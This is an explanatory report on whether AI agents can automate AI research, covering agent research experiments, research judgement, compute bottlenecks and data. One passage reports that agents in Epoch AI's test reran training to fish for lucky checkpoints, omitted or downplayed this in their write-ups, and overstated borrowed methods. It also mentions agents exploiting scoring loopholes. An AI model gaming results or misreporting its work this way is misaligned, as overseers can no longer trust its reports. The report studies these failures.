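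All this auditing takes human time, which automatic checks are mainly meant to save. If a company trains a model on a score with a loophole, the training also rewards the model for exploiting the loophole.

### A research project with a score attached

Optimising code is only a small part of research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents had more freedom. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an AI safety problem that may matter a great deal if people one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another and tried again.

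They could measure their progress because the problem has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reaches 75 recovers three-quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. The comparison shows that a company can get a much better result on this measure by buying a lot of agent hours. It doesn't show that an hour of an agent's time is worth more than an hour of a researcher's, because two people working 40-hour weeks would put in only 80 hours.

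Anthropic describes this as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project end to end. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead lists it among projects that a program can verify. Both descriptions are partly right. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and so made many of the decisions that make research open-ended.

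The result also failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that optimize a score in a small setting may well find methods that work only there. People then need slower and more expensive tests to find out which methods are useful. A project like this frees researchers from running experiments, but it makes the choice of score more important because the agents will pursue whatever it measures.

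### Inventing a method

Epoch AI gave agents a task that was scored but seemed to require a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. That baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

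On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, but Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI R&D, so its result may understate what the underlying model could do.

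Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good one, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated the novelty of borrowed methods. Owen and Bye had to check every claim by hand, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

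Epoch AI's further tests suggest that a lack of ideas does not fully explain why the agents fell short. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did not match its results either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. The agents evidently had trouble getting a known idea to work, which takes persistence and judgment about which negative results to believe.

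The test is also hard because SDPO is a published success. Nobody knows how many human researchers would have found something as good with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, and most would probably have failed too. Giving several researchers the same task and budget would be a fairer comparison, but an expensive one. The current result is based on a single method and doesn't measure how far the agents are from a typical researcher.

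Prime Intellect, an AI company that runs autonomous research experiments, reached a compatible finding in a different way. It cut its agents off from the internet, in case access to other people's solutions had discouraged them from thinking of their own, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. However, the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. Those differences suggest that these skills are not fixed.

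### Research that only experts can judge

When a research task has no score, someone has to read the work to judge it. Developers have sometimes submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review, and a few have been good enough for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also easily generate many papers and report only the acceptances.

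In their alternative, the "shadow evaluation", they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the original authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether people can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other is about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed. For each, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for chips, and full web access. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

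The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 and the paper on changed data a 1. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews, and they found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The engineering also went well. The agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, although nine of the eleven collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand expected them to get stuck in unresolvable errors. What went wrong was nearly everything that depended on deciding what to do next. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

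| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes a publishable result | Rejected good hypotheses after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments |
| No return to the beginning | Made small corrections but never restarted; one ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then kept to the same course |
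| Poor sense of time and money | Left more than half of their $3,000 unspent; one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline |
| Drift from instructions | Exceeded the page limit and cut exploration short; one planned 42 hours of it and settled on a method after 5 |

Several of these result from giving up on ideas too early. The agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it badly, dropped it and moved on to something safer. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, said that agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". After trying a few signals from inside the model that didn't work, the other agent concluded that no such signal could work, which its grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

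The AI reviewers found serious problems, but the agents made poor use of the reviews. In some fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. However, it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. If AI systems can recognise bad research more reliably than they can produce good research, companies could use them as the missing check and train on their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

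Unlike the agents in the speedruns, these agents did not game their results in any significant way. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported their negative findings. This may be because they had no score to raise, but with only two main runs, the model or the instructions could also explain it.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. A software fault reset the agents' sessions 14 times in one run and 5 in the other. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To address the likely objection that the agents had poor tools, the team repeated the task on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's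 own Codex. That agent improved on the earlier ones by finding a real dataset to work with, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

A larger limitation is that people still provided the question. Choosing a question worth months of work is arguably the hardest part of research, and none of these experiments tests it.

### Ordinary research work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in *We tried to automate Epoch* by the standards Epoch applies to human work. The leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

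Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so this 17-point gap suggests that the index does not reliably predict how well a model does research.

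On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings, like the agents in the shadow evaluations. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it less likely that AI reviewers could replace expert judgement, at least when a model reviews itself. However, if the October and November scores are comparable, one company's best model gained 17 points in a single release. Epoch AI is grading work it knows well by its own standards, so the grades are informed but specific to one small organisation.

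### Whether research judgement is improving

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and picked out 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion.

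Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026, or about 17 more of the 129 moments. The gain is real but modest, and it could be much smaller or larger in another sample. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was about to go wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Neither figure therefore means that the model has better judgement than the researcher.

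As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Taken together, the two results allow a rough calculation. If a share q of a researcher's decisions resemble the weak moments and the rest resemble the strong ones, the model's overall rate of winning is

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

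This exceeds one half only when q is above about 0.68. So the model's suggestions would be better than a researcher's own choices most of the time only if the researcher went wrong at more than about two-thirds of such moments. This comparison underrates the model a little, because a suggestion as good as a strong human move might not count as a win. The judge also had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out, since nobody carried it out.

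The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more useful than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. But it shows only that models are getting better at spotting a researcher's mistakes. Showing that they are approaching a good researcher's judgement would require a similar rise on the strong moments, and Anthropic gives only one figure for those, about 20 per cent.

### Another skill to learn, or a lasting limit

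Anthropic argues that AI systems may acquire research taste, as they have other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. There is some evidence for this beyond Anthropic's own test. Fable tried shrinking pictures, which its predecessors had only considered. Kirgis and colleagues support their finding that agents adapt poorly by citing an Epoch AI study in which leading models failed to improve at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Newer models have since done better. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 improved substantially over 10 games.

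Anthropic also argues that judgement may matter less than people think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make progress by making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, researchers can oversee far more work than before by delegating everything except the choice of direction.

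The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning works best with a quick and accurate score, and good judgement rarely gets one. A researcher may not find out for months whether a project was worth starting, and never finds out what the rejected projects would have produced. If models acquire judgement mainly from such slow and incomplete feedback, it will improve more slowly than coding did. Anthropic concedes that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that producing it could take a new idea.

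Better instructions have not solved the problem either. In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too quickly, so Kirgis and colleagues told them to spend more time exploring. They also asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' set-up, but it made sweeping changes based on a single run, the same error it was trying to correct. The agents still settled too quickly in the main runs. More reasoning before each step improved the literature reviews and the writing, but the main failures remained.

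The disagreement is partly about whether skill at scored tasks carries over to open-ended research. Running many experiments might teach a model which early results to trust, and that would help in research without a score. The disagreement is also about how much of frontier AI development is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. The NanoGPT contest suggests that scored tasks and open-ended research aren't sharply separate. Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights during training, was a deep idea that a person first developed for that contest, and AI developers have since adopted it widely. Developing Muon still took original thought, but the contest's score quickly showed that the idea was good.

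Present evidence better supports the view that agents' judgement is improving than the view that it is a permanent limit. The failures are real and consistent across several experiments, but the models tested were at most a few months old, and a single release can change the result. Nothing yet shows an agent matching a good researcher at deciding what to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations on more papers with stronger models. If those agents restart after a failed approach and test their best ideas properly, judgement will look much more like a skill that develops as models improve. The case for a lasting limit will be considerably stronger if they only write tidier papers about weak negative results.

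## Computing power for experiments

Even a researcher with perfect judgement about which experiments to run would need chips to run them. Within months, coding agents multiplied the research labour available to the leading companies, but these companies can add chips only as fast as manufacturers, electricity suppliers and investors allow. How much a chip shortage slows research depends on how well extra labour can substitute for experiments.

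### What experiments cost

Developers measure compute in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into dollars by estimating the chip-hours a run needs and multiplying by the hourly rental price. Their standard chip, Nvidia's H800, can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second. They assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that rate and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

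At 25 per cent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. A trial run a hundredth of that size costs $2.25 million. A researcher who wants to compare five new orderings of the training texts with the old one needs six such runs, which cost $13.5 million. With trial runs a thousandth of the full size, the same comparison costs $1.35 million. The number of ideas a company can afford to test therefore depends heavily on how small a trial run it will trust.

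Companies spend far more on this exploration than on the runs that produce their models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The total is based on news reports that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research spending in 2024. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, it estimated the cost of the final run from the likely size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 chips) and the likely length of the run (90 to 165 days). The reported figures come from investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year, and outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates "training"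 from "research".

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which allowed Denain and Wu to check whether OpenAI was unusual.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
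| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough. MiniMax's share depends on a single video model whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without that model the share falls to about 12 per cent. The figures also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments make up a smaller share of operations than of spending because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, as jobs fail and people stop to debug them. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

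The money that doesn't go to final runs pays for trial runs, artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. A company that lags behind the leaders can skip some exploration by copying what worked for them. MiniMax's higher share fits that explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

Agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of that model family, reports that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference, which runs coding agents for OpenAI's own staff, grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, but OpenAI doesn't give the current level. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would hardly affect experiments, while a rise from 0.3 to 30 per cent would take almost a third of the compute away from other research. OpenAI cautions that such figures measure adoption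 and do not by themselves measure research progress. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on what companies spend on inference for research and found none.

### Why small experiments can mislead

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used experiments to work out how developers should divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They recommended adding relatively little text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Other researchers have since traced the discrepancy partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. At those sizes the two rules work about equally well, and their results diverge only in larger runs.

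This is one of two cases in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, find that an improvement grows with scale. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They first removed the improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of 2, and all of them together less than a factor of 10. Published estimates for innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. At small scale, the combined gain was therefore less than a factor of 100, which is less than 1 per cent of the earlier estimate.

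They found much of it by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352. The 2022 rule for dividing the budget contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. This total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate, but far closer to it than the small-scale figure.

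Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the lead of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year when compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, which means it slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A trial using a hundredth of the full compute would therefore show only about a fifth of the Transformer's lead. An advantage that large would still be obvious at a fifth of its size, but a smaller one could be indistinguishable from noise. Some good methods may even perform worse than existing ones in small tests, so a sensible researcher would discard them.

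Improvements can also yield less together than their separate gains predict. Multiplying the separate gains in this study predicts a total gain of a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements yielded 7.9. A laboratory whose agents test a hundred changes one by one will still have to pay for runs that test them together.

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. It is still reasonably good evidence that small trials would have correctly judged most of the changes to Transformers since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested, because these helped about equally at every size they tried. But the two exceptions account for 88 per cent of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic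 scale. A large number of agents with few chips could probably find many ordinary improvements, but would be much less likely to recognise an advance like the Transformer.

The same finding complicates forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing, because past algorithmic progress may have come partly from larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a network design that uses only some of its parts for each word might be worth a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. Someone who compares today's methods with those of ten years ago would credit algorithms with gains that came from the growth in compute. But compute grows much less from one quarter to the next, and Davidson guesses that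 companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. He asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is constant:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is the compute available for research, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the two inputs are complements.

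Suppose that K stays at 1, a = 0.5, and L and Y both start at 1. If ρ = −0.5, the labour term L^ρ equals 1/√L, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The expression in square brackets then falls towards 0.5, and Y rises towards 0.5^(−2) = 4, so adding labour can never make research more than four times as fast. If ρ = −0.2, the limit is 0.5^(−5) = 32.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
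|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | No limit |

The column for ten times the labour is closest to present conditions, since Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift at about 12. The values in that column differ by less than a factor of two, but the limits in the last column range from 2 to infinity. A company could therefore measure its current acceleration quite well and still learn very little about its eventual limit.

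### One history, two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. Over the past decade an operation has become much cheaper relative to an hour of a researcher's time. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. If they are strong complements, the ratio should have moved less than prices did. In the model this gives a simple equation, where w is the wage and r the price of compute:

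ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The slope of the line is the elasticity. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the business database PitchBook and the size of training runs from Epoch AI. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

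The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was σ = 2.58, which means they are strong substitutes. When wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28 per cent more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu then adjusted for the growth in model size. An experiment that was close to full size in 2016 is tiny by 2024 standards and may not show much about a new model. So they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it spent on training. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

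The same purchases support two different results, depending on whether the price of compute is measured per operation or per near-frontier experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute while the price of an operation fell, which usually happens when buyers are using the cheaper thing in place of something else, in this case researchers' labor. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages over those years, and if people spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets more expensive, they usually can't do without it.

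With a = 0.5, the first estimate implies that a thousand times as much labour would make research about 330 times as fast with the same compute, while the second implies no acceleration.

The data can't show which is right, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they spent on research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so it never changes in their data. They acknowledge this could make the second estimate badly wrong. In effect, that estimate shows only how headcount moved with prices after adjusting for the size of training runs, and it contains no separate information about experiments.

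The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. If final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, the rest of its R&D used nine times as much compute as those runs. An error of that size would not affect the regressions if it had stayed constant throughout the decade, because they depend on changes rather than levels. It would matter a great deal if companies had shifted compute between final runs and other R&D as they grew.

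The estimates also have ordinary statistical problems. PitchBook's data doesn't separate researchers from sales staff, and a company that sees a promising opportunity may hire people and rent chips at the same time, whatever the price of either. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first estimate were correct. This doesn't prove the second estimate right, since both models could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

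### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill, who have reviewed the evidence on software-driven acceleration, argue that researchers should run experiments because more analysis of the same patchy data will achieve little. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. Random assignment would avoid the problem that successful teams tend to attract both people and chips. Another experiment would take methods that worked in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones to see how often the results carry over. Ho and Whitfill admit that the most informative version needs a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

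Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Managers' answers to the survey could distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two results, but not between values of ρ from −0.5 to 0. With a = 0.5, doubling labour alone makes research 1.47 times as fast if σ is 2.58, and no faster if σ is zero. The same doubling makes research 1.37 times as fast at ρ = −0.5, 1.40 times at ρ = −0.2 and 1.41 times at ρ = 0. No manager can judge progress that finely, although those three values of ρ imply limits of 4, 32 and infinity on how many times as fast research can become by adding labour alone. Questions about a hundredfold increase in labour would separate them better, but nobody has experienced one.

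Companies could also publish how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three kinds of public measurement. A few years of such figures from several companies would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study.

### The case for a weak compute bottleneck

Without good estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, some people have used estimates from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, unlimited labour could make it only about six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, gives several reasons to doubt the comparison.

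The elasticity estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. Automation could change it by a factor of many thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also tend to be short-term. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and elasticities come out closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a laboratory would presumably have to try out new ways of working, and those trials could need the same scarce chips.

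Factory data also reflect what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, whereas automated researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers would speed up progress, an effect the manufacturing estimates can't capture.

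Better researchers can also get more out of each chip. They can design experiments that answer more than one question, stop hopeless runs early and remove waste from the code. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives direct evidence of the last of these. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level code that runs OpenAI's models and, together with related improvements, cut serving costs by 20 per cent, so the same budget serves a quarter more work. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that predicts the next few words for the main model to check, which made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. Although these are OpenAI's own figures, from a post promoting the model, and concern serving customers more than research, they show that AI labour can substitute for additional chips.

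This kind of saving is limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if low-level code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential, better code can at most double the chip's output. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and that compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a model of given ability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Better algorithms would then increase both inputs to research. An opponent can answer that a company wants to know what works in its next model rather than in last year's, and that the number of experiments it can run close to the next model's size stays fixed as long as it spends its efficiency gains on making its best models more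 capable.

Davidson argues against this answer. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there is enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently hasn't.

This is a good argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, it counts the whole world's compute, while each laboratory depends mostly on its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues put the long-run growth of training compute at four to five times a year, so the number of near-frontier experiments OpenAI could run may hardly have fallen. Second, the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress kept up partly because larger runs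 made existing methods such as the Transformer more valuable. This looks like algorithmic progress even if researchers are discovering less, and it would stop if compute stopped growing.

Davidson also finds the low limits in the table implausible. He doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up algorithmic progress by at most a factor of ten, and he doubts even a limit of 30. He therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept the low limits. His judgement rests on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, and because they have never had such help, they may overestimate or underestimate its effect.

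Davidson argues that, within his range, compute would matter little at first and much more later. The table broadly supports him up to a hundred times today's labour, where the pace is 6 to 10 times the present one. At a thousand times today's labour, the pace differs by a factor of three between the two ends of the range. In April 2025 he gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 within a year. Such a wide estimate is reasonable given how little anyone knows about σ.

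### How quickly compute is growing

No leading company's compute is fixed. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power grew even faster, roughly 17-fold over the two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing power went to R&D and the rest to serving customers, a split that depends on commercial pressures as well as on research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

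This growth makes it harder to tell what has accelerated research. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling R&D compute then makes progress 37 per cent faster with labour unchanged. When Tadepalli allows for the probable growth in Anthropic's R&D compute, the share due to AI falls below half. His estimate depends on how much extra compute Anthropic gave its researchers. If the company bought those chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause of the acceleration.

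Near-frontier experiments may also need less computing power than outsiders have assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. He also writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic employee has clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning. Another participant notes that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

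Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 25 per cent of their peak speed, these could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. If half of them were available for research, they could complete the equivalent of about 46 runs of that size a year, or 4,600 trials at a hundredth of the size. That is a lot of experiments for a human research staff, but not for one that can use thousands of AI agents. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and OpenAI expects it to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

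The leading companies can't keep expanding at this pace for long just by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025. If they started from 25 per cent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry built chips and data centres.

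Speeding up that construction would be difficult. According to Epoch AI, the industry's capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, and accelerating it further would require dramatic economic changes. Electricity is another limit. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million American homes. If its power use continued to triple every year, it would need about 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027, enough for more than 13 million homes.

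Hardware is also improving faster at running agents than at training models. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If a company's own chips followed the same trend and it kept the same split between agents and experiments, it would have 4.6 times as much agent labour but only 2.6 times as much compute for experiments. Each agent would then have just over half as much compute for experiments as the year before.

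## Data for training models and for learning to do research

Chips limit how many experiments a company can run, but what a model learns in training also depends on the data. Language models learn first from ordinary text and then from practice tasks that a program can grade. To do research well, they may also need records of how skilled researchers work, and these records are much scarcer.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three types of data bottleneck. A company may lack quantity and need more of the kind of data it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. It may lack quality and need better examples of the same skills. Or it may lack coverage and need examples of skills that its data don't show at all. For instance, a collection of finished financial spreadsheets doesn't show how anyone built them.

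### Text for general training

Most text for general training comes from the web. Collecting it is easy, so most of the work is choosing what to keep. Nvidia trained models of the same size, with the same compute, on three filtered collections of web pages. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models' average scores on ten benchmarks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1. That gap is larger than the gain from Canon layers, the network component the paper tests.

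AI can extend this supply by rewriting it. The best of the three collections contains rewritten pages, which may be why it did well. In earlier experiments by the same project, a model often couldn't answer questions about a fact it had seen 100 times in identical words, but it could when the wording varied. Rewriting helps a model learn what people have already written, but it adds no new facts.

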